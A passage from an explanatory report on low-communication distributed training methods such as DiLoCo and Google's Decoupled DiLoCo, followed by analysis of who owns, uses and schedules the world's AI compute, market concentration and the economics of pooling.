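An extreme case is an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient. Suppose two sites compute gradients of 3 and −1 for the same weight. Ordinary training averages them to 1 and takes a full step. In DiLoCo, the two sites take full steps in opposite directions, which cancel out. Belilovsky and colleagues tested several optimisers with 8 to 96 copies of the model. As the number of copies grew, the optimisers that spread the random variation in their updates evenly over all directions fell least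 behind ordinary training.

Charles and colleagues measured how the drop in quality changes with model size. They tuned the settings separately for each size up to 2.4 billion parameters, with H = 30. The table shows the difference in loss from ordinary data-parallel training, where positive numbers are worse.

| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
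| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

These percentages look small, but loss falls slowly as models grow. For ordinary training, the researchers fitted the curve

loss ≈ 18.129 × N^(−0.0953)

where N is the number of parameters and the amount of training data grows in proportion to N. On this curve, a loss 1.1% higher corresponds to a model about 11% smaller, which takes about a fifth less compute to train. Using eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters therefore wastes roughly a fifth of the compute.

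The first column also shows that the outer optimiser improves training even with a single copy. A company could use it at one site, so that column is the right baseline for measuring how much splitting the job worsens results. With eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters, results are about 1.5% worse than that baseline.

The gap shrinks as models grow, but it is uncertain how far this continues. The curve fitted for two copies predicted the 10-billion-parameter result almost exactly. The curve for four copies, 19.762 × N^(−0.0992), implies a loss about 0.4% lower than ordinary training at that size, but the actual loss was 0.3% higher. The settings for this run were predicted from smaller models, so better tuning might have closed the gap.

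The best outer learning rate depends on the number of copies and on H, but hardly at all on model size, so engineers can tune it on small models.

### Merging without waiting

The streaming version still requires all sites to keep pace, so one failed or slow site delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its system divides the job into "learners", each with its own accelerators, data and copy of the model. A separate program, the syncer, keeps the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors.

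The model is divided into 24 fragments of similar size, and the syncer updates one fragment per step, so each fragment gets an update every 24 steps:

1. The learners report how many steps they have taken and how many tokens they have processed since they last received the fragment.
2. The syncer waits for a minimum number of reports, usually just one. It then allows a little extra time, the grace window, for others to arrive.
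3. It fetches the fragment from the learners that reported, merges their changes and applies the outer optimiser.
4. It sends the new fragment to all learners, which overwrite their own versions.

The learners keep training throughout. The grace window uses only spare time, because the new fragment is not due until two steps later. If a step takes 10 seconds, the first report takes 3, and merging and sending take 7, then 10 of the 20 seconds are left for the window.

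In a test with two types of TPU, the slowest learners were at least 18% slower than the fastest. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the model scored an average of 37.6 on image tasks, but only 84% of the chips' time was useful. When the syncer went ahead after one report, no time was lost but the score fell to 25.7. With the grace window, the score was 37.0 and still no time was lost.

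Learners that have done more work count for more in the merge. Each one's weight is

w = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose learner A takes 24 steps with 1 million tokens each, and learner B takes 12 steps of the same size. Learner C has lost half its chips, so it takes 24 steps with half a million tokens each. Their weights are 24, 12 and 6. B and C have processed the same amount of data, but C gets half of B's weight because it used fewer tokens per step, which makes its gradients less reliable.

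Averaging shrinks the learners' changes to the model, because they point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel out. With eight learners, the average is only about 1/√8, or 35%, as long as a typical individual change. The syncer corrects for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately, then combining them. This made little consistent difference with eight learners, but with 16 it raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the image score from 28.2 to 33.6.

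If a learner fails, the syncer gives it a weight of zero and continues with the others. After a short interruption, the learner resumes with its old weights and receives new fragments in the usual way. After a long one, it needs a fresh copy of the model:

1. The learner reconnects and waits for the next fragment from the syncer, which carries a time stamp.
2. It asks a healthy learner for its weights and inner optimiser state. The healthy learner sends them once it has received an update with the same time stamp.
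3. During the transfer, the returning learner stores all new fragments that arrive. It then applies them to its copy and rejoins the training.

The other learners keep training during the transfer. New sites can join a job in the same way, which would let a company use chips that are free for only part of the day. In an experiment that simulated this daily cycle, four permanent learners and up to 12 temporary ones finished training in 62% of the time the four needed alone, using the same total compute and reaching similar quality. Ordinary training with the same extra chips took 80%.

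### What Google tested

One simulation estimated the bandwidth needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with one-second steps and chips computing 95% of the time. Ordinary training needed 198 Gbit/s. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbit/s with compression to 4 bits and 3.3 Gbit/s without it, which is still 60 times less than ordinary training. In a separate training test, compression raised the loss by 0.09% and barely changed the text scores, but the average image score fell from 36.6 to 34.4.

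Another simulation assumed 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, 88% of chip time went into useful training. Ordinary training reached 58% with software Google already has, which lets a job continue on fewer chips when some fail, and 27% without it. Google's announcement of the system, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with the 27%.

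The failure rate assumed in Google's simulation is also high. Meta's engineers reported a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or one per GPU every 3.4 years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 350,000 do in the simulation. For 300,000 chips, the simulation gives 96% useful time for Decoupled DiLoCo and 80% for ordinary training that can continue on fewer chips after failures. That gain is substantial, but much smaller than the one in the headline comparison.

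The quality results come from real training runs on roughly a thousand chips. When a simulated chip failed, the researchers reduced the data in the real job's steps to match. Most of the models were simplified versions of Google's Gemma 4. The table compares ordinary training with training split across eight learners, in runs without failures. Each score is an average over seven tests, and higher is better.

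| Model | Training tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, decoupled | Images, ordinary | Images, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
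| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

Differences of less than a point mean little, since the 5-billion-parameter model's image score under ordinary training varied by almost that much between failure scenarios. The text scores are about equal. The image scores are less consistent, falling two points in one case and rising 1.5 in another. With simulated failures at 1.2 million chips, the 5-billion-parameter run scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on images, so frequent failures did little harm.

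Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter non-Gemma model with eight learners spread across the United States. The links carried only 2 to 5 Gbit/s, yet the job ran about as fast as it did in a single data centre. According to Douillard, it was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. The researchers call that comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning conventional training would reserve much more bandwidth. The experiment is good evidence that the method works over ordinary long-distance links, but the reported results cover only speed, not model quality.

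### Exact or approximate training

Meta has so far avoided such methods. Li and colleagues write that they consider only "lossless" solutions, which leave the mathematics of training unchanged, because anything else could interfere with optimising and debugging models. They give no evidence for this.

Debugging is still a reasonable concern. When a large run goes wrong, engineers have to find out whether the data, model, hardware or software caused the problem. DiLoCo adds another possible cause and more settings to tune. The decoupled version also makes runs harder to repeat, because the result depends on which learners happen to report in time.

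Google's system addresses the last problem by recording every merge, update and failure, so engineers can replay the recording and get exactly the same weights. A replay helps them find a software fault, but they cannot use it to determine whether ordinary training would have had the same trouble.

The two companies also face different conditions. Meta's largest jobs run across neighbouring buildings with fast links, so communicating rarely would help them little. In simulation, Meta's job slowed by 7% over 200 kilometres when no packets were lost. Charles and colleagues found that training with four copies at 10 billion parameters raised the model's loss by 0.3%, which is equivalent to losing about 6% of the training compute. At such distances, communicating rarely may therefore be about as efficient as training in step. Over ordinary links between distant regions, training in step can become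 impractically slow.

Approximate methods can also communicate often. *DeToNATION* describes a system in which groups of accelerators synchronise only the fast-changing part of their gradients. This system would face the same objection at Meta.

Google's largest model in these tests had 12 billion parameters, although volunteers have used a related method to train one with 72 billion. To settle the question at frontier scale, a company would need to train the same large model twice with the same data and compute, keeping the sites synchronised in one run and letting them communicate rarely in the other, and tune both runs equally well. It would then need to compare the models after all later stages of training, along with the total time and the hours engineers spent dealing with faults.

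Few companies would pay for two frontier runs to find out. A cheaper test would train pairs of models at, say, 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters, with four and eight sites, and publish the predicted losses beforehand. If the gap in loss disappeared as predicted, Meta's insistence on exact methods would be hard to justify for distant regions. If it stayed at a few tenths of a percent, as it did with four copies at 10 billion parameters, a company with fast links would have good reason to keep training synchronously.

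## Who owns the world's AI compute, and who uses it?

Only companies with accelerators in several places can train across data centres, and few have enough accelerators to do so. Counting these companies is difficult because the owner of an accelerator is often not its user.

AI compute can be owned by one company and used by another, as at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe and Blue Owl own all or part of the site, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, which makes it the owner of the compute. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses the chips but has no stake in the site. Whoever runs the scheduler also controls which jobs get the chips first.

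### Five companies own most of the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five are the largest American hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on a very large scale.

The estimates count accelerators in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

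The table's fleet figures for Google and Meta come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Those for the other three companies come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reports Epoch AI's estimates. The shares assume a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Company | H100-equivalents owned, end of 2025 | Share of world total | Main chips |
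|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | Its own TPUs (3.7 million), Nvidia (1.2 million) |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | Nvidia |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12.5% | Nvidia, its own Trainium chips |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% | Nvidia (1.8 million), AMD (0.5 million) |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | Nvidia |

Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). CoreWeave owns about 4% and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about 3%. Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, often called neoclouds, may own most of the rest.

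### How to count another company's chips

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from chip sales. It uses Nvidia's revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips the company has sold, then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly said that its largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI takes financial analysts' estimates of how much each of these customers buys and adjusts them to fit Nvidia's statements and the customers' own investment figures. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% to Oracle.

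Revenue slightly understates the number of chips these companies receive, because they pay less per chip. If they make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the market average, is

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With h = 0.5 and a discount of 10%, this is 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06, so a company with 21% of the revenue gets about 22% of the chips.

Custom chips are easier to assign to an owner. Through 2025, Epoch AI counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's, because neither company is known to have delivered them to outside buyers. It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which exist in much smaller numbers.

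Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, then reports the median result and a range that contains 90% of the results. For Google's fleet, that range is 4.25 to 5.85 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI originally put the five companies' share at about two-thirds. In April 2026, it discovered that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips a second time among those of unnamed owners, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. Removing a million from the total of 21 million raises the five companies' share from 67% to 71%, so this correction can account for the entire difference.

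Two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ in memory, networking and software, and so in how well they train a model. The estimates count chips when the manufacturer records the sale, which can be months before the chips start running. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, probably only 12 to 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

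These ownership shares are now almost a year old, and the industry has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Google will not own all of these chips. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own and was due to receive about 600,000 in 2026. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, those chips would equal 1.4 million H100s, more than Oracle's fleet at the end of 2025.

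Nvidia's sales also showed signs of spreading beyond the five hyperscalers. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, their share of its data centre revenue fell to slightly over half, and other customers accounted for most of the growth. The 71% could therefore have risen or fallen since.

### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users of AI compute but own almost none of it. In 2025, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own huge fleets, but their AI labs, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, have to share them with the rest of each company. Google DeepMind also shares Google's fleet with outside customers.

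Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. xAI has merged with SpaceX and is now called SpaceXAI.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
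| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The evidence is much better for some developers than for others. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses this figure to estimate how many chips OpenAI had, based on the power needs of the chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the power-based estimate.

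The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in how the two companies compared. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much capacity as OpenAI, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips, or capacity that arrived late in the year, could explain some of this gap. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in Indiana independently supports a high figure, since it alone held chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s.

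The estimate for Google DeepMind multiplies three numbers:

4.98 million owned × 69% in operation × 46% for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

The 46% figure is partly guesswork. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half the company's machine learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half, for example when companies pay to use Gemini, and that DeepMind gets 57% of the other half. The average of the two is 46%, with a plausible range of 32 to 67%. Meta's split is just as uncertain, because the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users also need a lot of compute.

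The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world's working chips if 16 million were running and 51% if only 12 million were. In May, Epoch AI concluded that these developers probably used less than half of the total, and the newer figures support this unless chips took an unusually long time to install.

It is less clear how the rest of the chips were used. Likely uses include recommendation systems, work by smaller developers, freely available models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. Even the five developers use most of their compute for something other than training their next big model. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

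OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If two companies with 20% of the world's compute kept quadrupling it each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years. Epoch AI presents this as an illustration, not a forecast, since the two companies would eventually have no compute left to take over from others.

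### Who controls the scheduler

There are no published figures for the share of AI chips scheduled by the companies that own them, but the other estimates allow a rough lower limit. A company that uses its own chips normally schedules them too, as Meta does with MAST. At the end of 2025, Google had about 1.7 million working H100-equivalents that did not serve its cloud business, Meta had another 1.7 million, and xAI had about 0.6 million. Together they had about 4 million, between a quarter and a third of the chips in operation worldwide. The true share is higher because Microsoft and Amazon also use some of their own chips, though nobody outside those companies knows how many.

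Control of rented chips depends on the contract. A developer that rents a whole cluster can usually run its own scheduler on it and switch the chips between training and serving users. But cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to reassign those chips to research. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute includes such chips, which made up roughly 10% of the total in 2025. Its estimate for OpenAI probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, which may have equalled up to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Treating both companies the same way would increase OpenAI's estimated lead over Anthropic.

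The owner also decides who can use the chips. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a direct competitor in developing frontier AI. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year.

### Companies and governments

In 2019, the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. By March 2025, it was xAI's Colossus, which was more than 50 times as fast.

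*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of about 500 systems to trace changes in their ownership. To be included, a system had to be on a single campus, contain chips suitable for training large models, and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. Companies' share of the total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The performance of companies' leading systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for leading public systems.

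The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity because it relies on public information. Pilz and colleagues believe its distribution is broadly representative. If anything, it probably understates the private share, because public laboratories tend to announce their machines and submit them to international rankings, whereas Google says little about where its TPUs are.

Epoch AI's ownership figures are a useful check because they are based on sales, not announcements. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and the Chinese companies owned all but about 17% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so governments and universities outside China cannot have owned more than that. Their share was probably much smaller, because the 17% also includes dozens of neoclouds.

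National AI projects do not much change the concentration of compute in private firms. Nvidia says that "sovereign AI" (projects that strengthen a country's own AI capacity) made up 15% of its data centre revenue in 2025. Governments generally promote these projects, but according to Epoch AI, companies own them.

### Countries

In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the United States hosts about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. The gap in ownership is far wider. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI are all American, which puts the US share at 78% or more, while Chinese companies own just over 5%.

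Several differences between the datasets could explain why China's share is three times as large in one as in the other. The supercomputer data end in March 2025, and China's share of ownership was falling. With coverage as low as 10 to 20%, a few large systems could also shift a country's share noticeably.

The 5% excludes chips smuggled into China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that these amounted to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents over 2024 and 2025. Including them would raise China's share to between 7 and 13%. Epoch AI uses "Chinese" to mean that a company is based in China, not that the state owns its chips.

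Ownership and location also differ because companies operate abroad. American hyperscalers build data centres in many countries, and Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres outside China. Epoch AI's data on supercomputers includes a five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 will build it and operate it with American companies. Counting by location would assign its compute to the United Arab Emirates, while counting by ownership might assign most of it to the United States.

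Comparing individual sites avoids some of these problems. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. This is weak evidence of the two countries' totals, since China could have many medium-sized sites. But site size matters for training, because a company with smaller sites has to split a large job over more of them.

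### How concentrated is ownership?

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred companies with 1% each score 100. For AI compute, the five hyperscalers contribute

25² + 17² + 12.5² + 11.5² + 5² ≈ 1,230

The other owners add little to the index. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, with 4.3%. If nobody else in the remaining 29% has a larger share, each owner's squared share is at most 4.3 times its share, so together they add at most 4.3 × 29 ≈ 125. CoreWeave and xAI alone add about 25, so the index for the whole world is between roughly 1,250 and 1,350.

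Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is above 1,800. The authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated if its HHI is between 1,000 and 1,800, and AI compute falls in that range. It stays there despite the uncertainty about Google's fleet, because the five companies contribute between about 1,130 and 1,340 to the index across the 90% range for that fleet.

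The comparison is loose because the thresholds are meant for markets in which companies sell competing products. Meta, for example, had no cloud business in 2025, so developers could not rent its chips.

The index probably understates concentration in frontier training, meaning training at or near the largest scale of the time. It gives a chip in a small cluster the same weight as one in a site with hundreds of thousands, although small clusters with ordinary connections are hard to combine for one large job. If only owners with at least 500,000 H100-equivalents could train frontier models, the candidates would be the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI, excluding Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts only as a group. Their shares of the remaining 15.6 million H100-equivalents give an index of about 2,060, well into the highly concentrated range.

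The cutoff is arbitrary, and it raises the index by itself, since even seven equal companies would score 1,430. A cutoff based on single sites might be more realistic, but it would have to keep rising. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. It was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have each held the record.

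An index based on owners also leaves out developers that rent, such as OpenAI, which may have had more compute for frontier AI than anyone else. The five developers' shares of their combined 6.1 million H100-equivalents give an index of about 2,220. Five equal developers would score 2,000, so most of this concentration comes from the small number of developers counted, and relatively little from any one being far ahead. The count is also incomplete, because Epoch AI (2026) does not yet cover Chinese developers, some of which build competitive models with less compute.

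## Why has compute gathered in a few firms, and does pooling add to it?

Compute has gathered in a few firms partly because of its cost. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers has roughly doubled every year since 2019. In March 2025, the hardware in xAI's Colossus was worth about $7 billion, or $35,000 for each of its 200,000 chips. If the trend continues, the hardware for the leading system in 2030 will cost $200 billion.

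Very few companies can spend that much. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together spent $207 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

The table shows each company's spending and free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending. Meta's figures come from Meta (2026), Alphabet's from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, and Microsoft's quarterly figures from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Amazon's quarterly figures come from Finance.ua, and the annual plans for Amazon and Microsoft come from *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026).

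| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

These figures are only a rough guide to how much compute the companies are adding. Amazon's total includes spending on robots and satellites. When Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave the price of memory chips as the main reason, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. In July, Microsoft lowered its forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion because it had changed how it accounts for leases,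 though its plans stayed the same.

High cost also can't be the whole explanation. A company with $350 million could buy 10,000 chips at Colossus's price per chip and serve many users with them. Cost keeps small companies out mainly when a job needs a huge number of chips at once, as frontier training does.

### Money and work from other businesses

The largest owners could pay for their chips from businesses that were already very profitable. Meta took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter, mostly from advertising, and its operations generated $32.8 billion in cash, almost enough to cover its capital spending. Google's advertising brought in $82 billion. Alphabet could also borrow $28.7 billion and raise another $12.4 billion from new shares in the same quarter.

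These businesses also provide other uses for the chips. If a start-up buys 50,000 GPUs and nobody uses its model, the GPUs may sit idle, but Meta can use them in the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Outside estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that these systems used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. Having another use for the chips makes a large purchase less risky, though there seems to be no public estimate of how much this is worth.

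Spending now exceeds the cash coming in at three of the four companies. Amazon (2026) reported a free cash flow of −$42.4 billion for the year to September, compared with +$14.8 billion the year before. Alphabet's shares fell 12% the day after its results, their largest one-day fall ever. Both companies still plan to spend considerably more in 2027. Advertising and retail profits therefore better explain how these companies built their lead than how they will pay to keep it.

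### Contracts signed years ahead

A company with a strong balance sheet can also reserve capacity long before it exists. In mid-2026, Microsoft had $329.1 billion in data centre leases that had not yet started, according to CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise*. Meta had committed to almost $700 billion in future spending, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*.

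Early commitments are valuable when supply is short. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year, and it suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium for xAI's Colossus 1. Jassy said that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet the year's demand. Still, the totals for Microsoft and Meta don't separate chips, buildings and power, and they don't show how much capacity smaller buyers sought but couldn't get.

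AI developers make long-term commitments too, mostly to the same few cloud providers. In April 2026, Anthropic signed agreements with both Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of additional capacity. Microsoft's customers had contracted to pay it $677 billion in future, 73% more than a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. That figure covers all of Microsoft's business contracts, including those for ordinary software.

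Such agreements can reinforce concentration. The developer gets chips it could not afford to buy, and the cloud company gets a reason to build more. Some cloud companies also own stakes in their customers. For the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion in non-operating income before tax, primarily from its investments in Anthropic. Amazon therefore gains from Anthropic's growth as both a supplier of computing and a shareholder.

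### In-house chips

Designing a chip costs the same however many the company makes. Suppose a design costs $500 million. That adds $50,000 to each chip if the company makes 10,000, and $500 if it makes a million. Only a company with a very large fleet, or many outside buyers, can expect to recover the cost.

Google benefited most from designing its own chips. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPUs are the reason it held more compute than any other company at the end of 2025. Excluding TPUs, it had fewer H100-equivalents than Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, although without them it would presumably have bought more Nvidia chips.

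Microsoft started later. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has promoted its second-generation Maia chip as a cheaper way to run trained models, according to S&P Global (2026). In July he said that designing models and chips together had made Microsoft up to 40% more efficient, but the company has an interest in reporting a high figure.

### Does pooling favour large fleets?

All these causes would apply even if every data centre had its own queue. Fleet-wide scheduling could add to them, because a company that pools its regions needs fewer spare GPUs for busy days.

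Suppose the demand for GPUs in each region varies from day to day around a mean m, with standard deviation s, and follows a normal distribution. A region on its own has enough GPUs about 95% of the time if it has m + zs of them, with z = 1.64. So n separate regions need

n(m + zs)

Now let the regions share one pool, and suppose their demands vary independently. The means add up to nm. The variances add up to ns², so the standard deviation of the total is s√n. This grows more slowly than the number of regions because a busy day in one region often coincides with a quiet day in another. The pool needs

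nm + zs√n

With 10 regions, m = 10,000 and s = 2,000, the regions need 132,800 GPUs in total if they run separately and about 110,400 if they pool. Pooling cuts the number of GPUs by 17%, which saves about $780 million at $35,000 per GPU.

In this example, the pool also has enough GPUs for all ten regions more often than separate regions do. The pool has enough 95% of the time. If each region instead keeps enough for its own demand 95% of the time, all ten have enough at once only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To match the pool, the separate regions would need z = 2.57 and 151,400 GPUs in total, which raises the saving from pooling to 27%.

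Real demands are not independent, however. An AI boom, or a popular new model, makes every region busy at the same time. If the correlation between any two regions is ρ, the pool needs

nm + zs√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, this comes to about 124,300 GPUs, and the saving over 132,800 shrinks to 6%. With ρ = 1, pooling saves nothing. The formula also assumes that any job can run in any region, but data location and chip type often prevent this.

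To show whether pooling favours larger companies, the table compares companies that all pool their regions but have different numbers of them. It gives the spare GPUs each company needs as a percentage of its average demand.

| Regions in the pool | Independent demands | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 24% |
| 100 | 3% | 23% |

A company with one region is at a disadvantage. But if demand across regions has a correlation of 0.5, a company that grows from 10 regions to 100 reduces the GPUs it needs per unit of demand by less than 1%. Pooling may therefore help explain why small operators struggle, but it's a poor explanation for why five companies own so much more compute than the next ten.

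The mix of work may matter more than the number of regions. Requests from users peak during the day, while training jobs can often wait until night. If demand for one kind of work is high when demand for the other is low, the two are negatively correlated, and pooling saves more than it would if they were independent. Alibaba does this when it lends idle GPUs at quiet times. A company with search, advertising, a cloud business and an AI laboratory has more chances to do this than one that only trains models.

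A small developer can also get some of this benefit by renting compute from a cloud company. The company pools demand from all its customers, and competition may force it to pass on part of the saving. Pooling would then favour large clouds without necessarily putting their customers at a disadvantage.

No published study appears to measure how much of the concentration is due to scheduling. The utilisation that Microsoft reports for its pooled fleet would be a large advantage if today's competitors had much lower utilisation. A proper test would compare the cost of completed work at companies of different sizes, after accounting for the prices they pay for chips and power, but companies keep that information secret.

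### Other owners and other sellers

Several developments work against concentration, most visibly the growth of specialised AI clouds such as CoreWeave. They had only 2.5% of the cloud market in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group figures in Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031*. That market includes all cloud services, so their share of AI compute is larger, and CoreWeave alone owns about 4% of the world's AI compute. But its customers include Meta and Anthropic, so specialised clouds have spread the ownership of chips more than their use.

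Leasing does even less to spread control, because the landlord usually has no say over the chips in the building. Synergy estimates that hyperscalers operate 48% of the world's data centre capacity and lease about 40% of that from other companies. It expects the hyperscalers' share of capacity to reach 67% by 2031.

Developers that buy their own chips could do more to change who owns compute. Anthropic has ordered TPUs to own, and Alphabet now cites TPU sales as one reason for its cloud growth, so a chip that helped Google pull ahead is also helping one of its competitors. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua. The 2027 figure is larger than Amazon's plan for 2026. If SpaceX spends that much, it will add another giant owner, but access to compute will still be far from broad.

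Brokers that combine several clouds, such as the SkyPilot software described earlier, make it easier for customers to switch to whichever seller has free chips. They put downward pressure on prices and let small customers search a larger pool of chips. But they add no chips, so they help little when every cloud is full.

### Training by loosely connected groups

A more radical alternative is to train models on computers that belong to many people and communicate over the ordinary internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from hyperscalers' training across their own sites, though methods that reduce communication help with both.

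The table gives the estimated compute for four of the largest runs, based on the usual rule that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

| Run | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Consilience, first run | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² |
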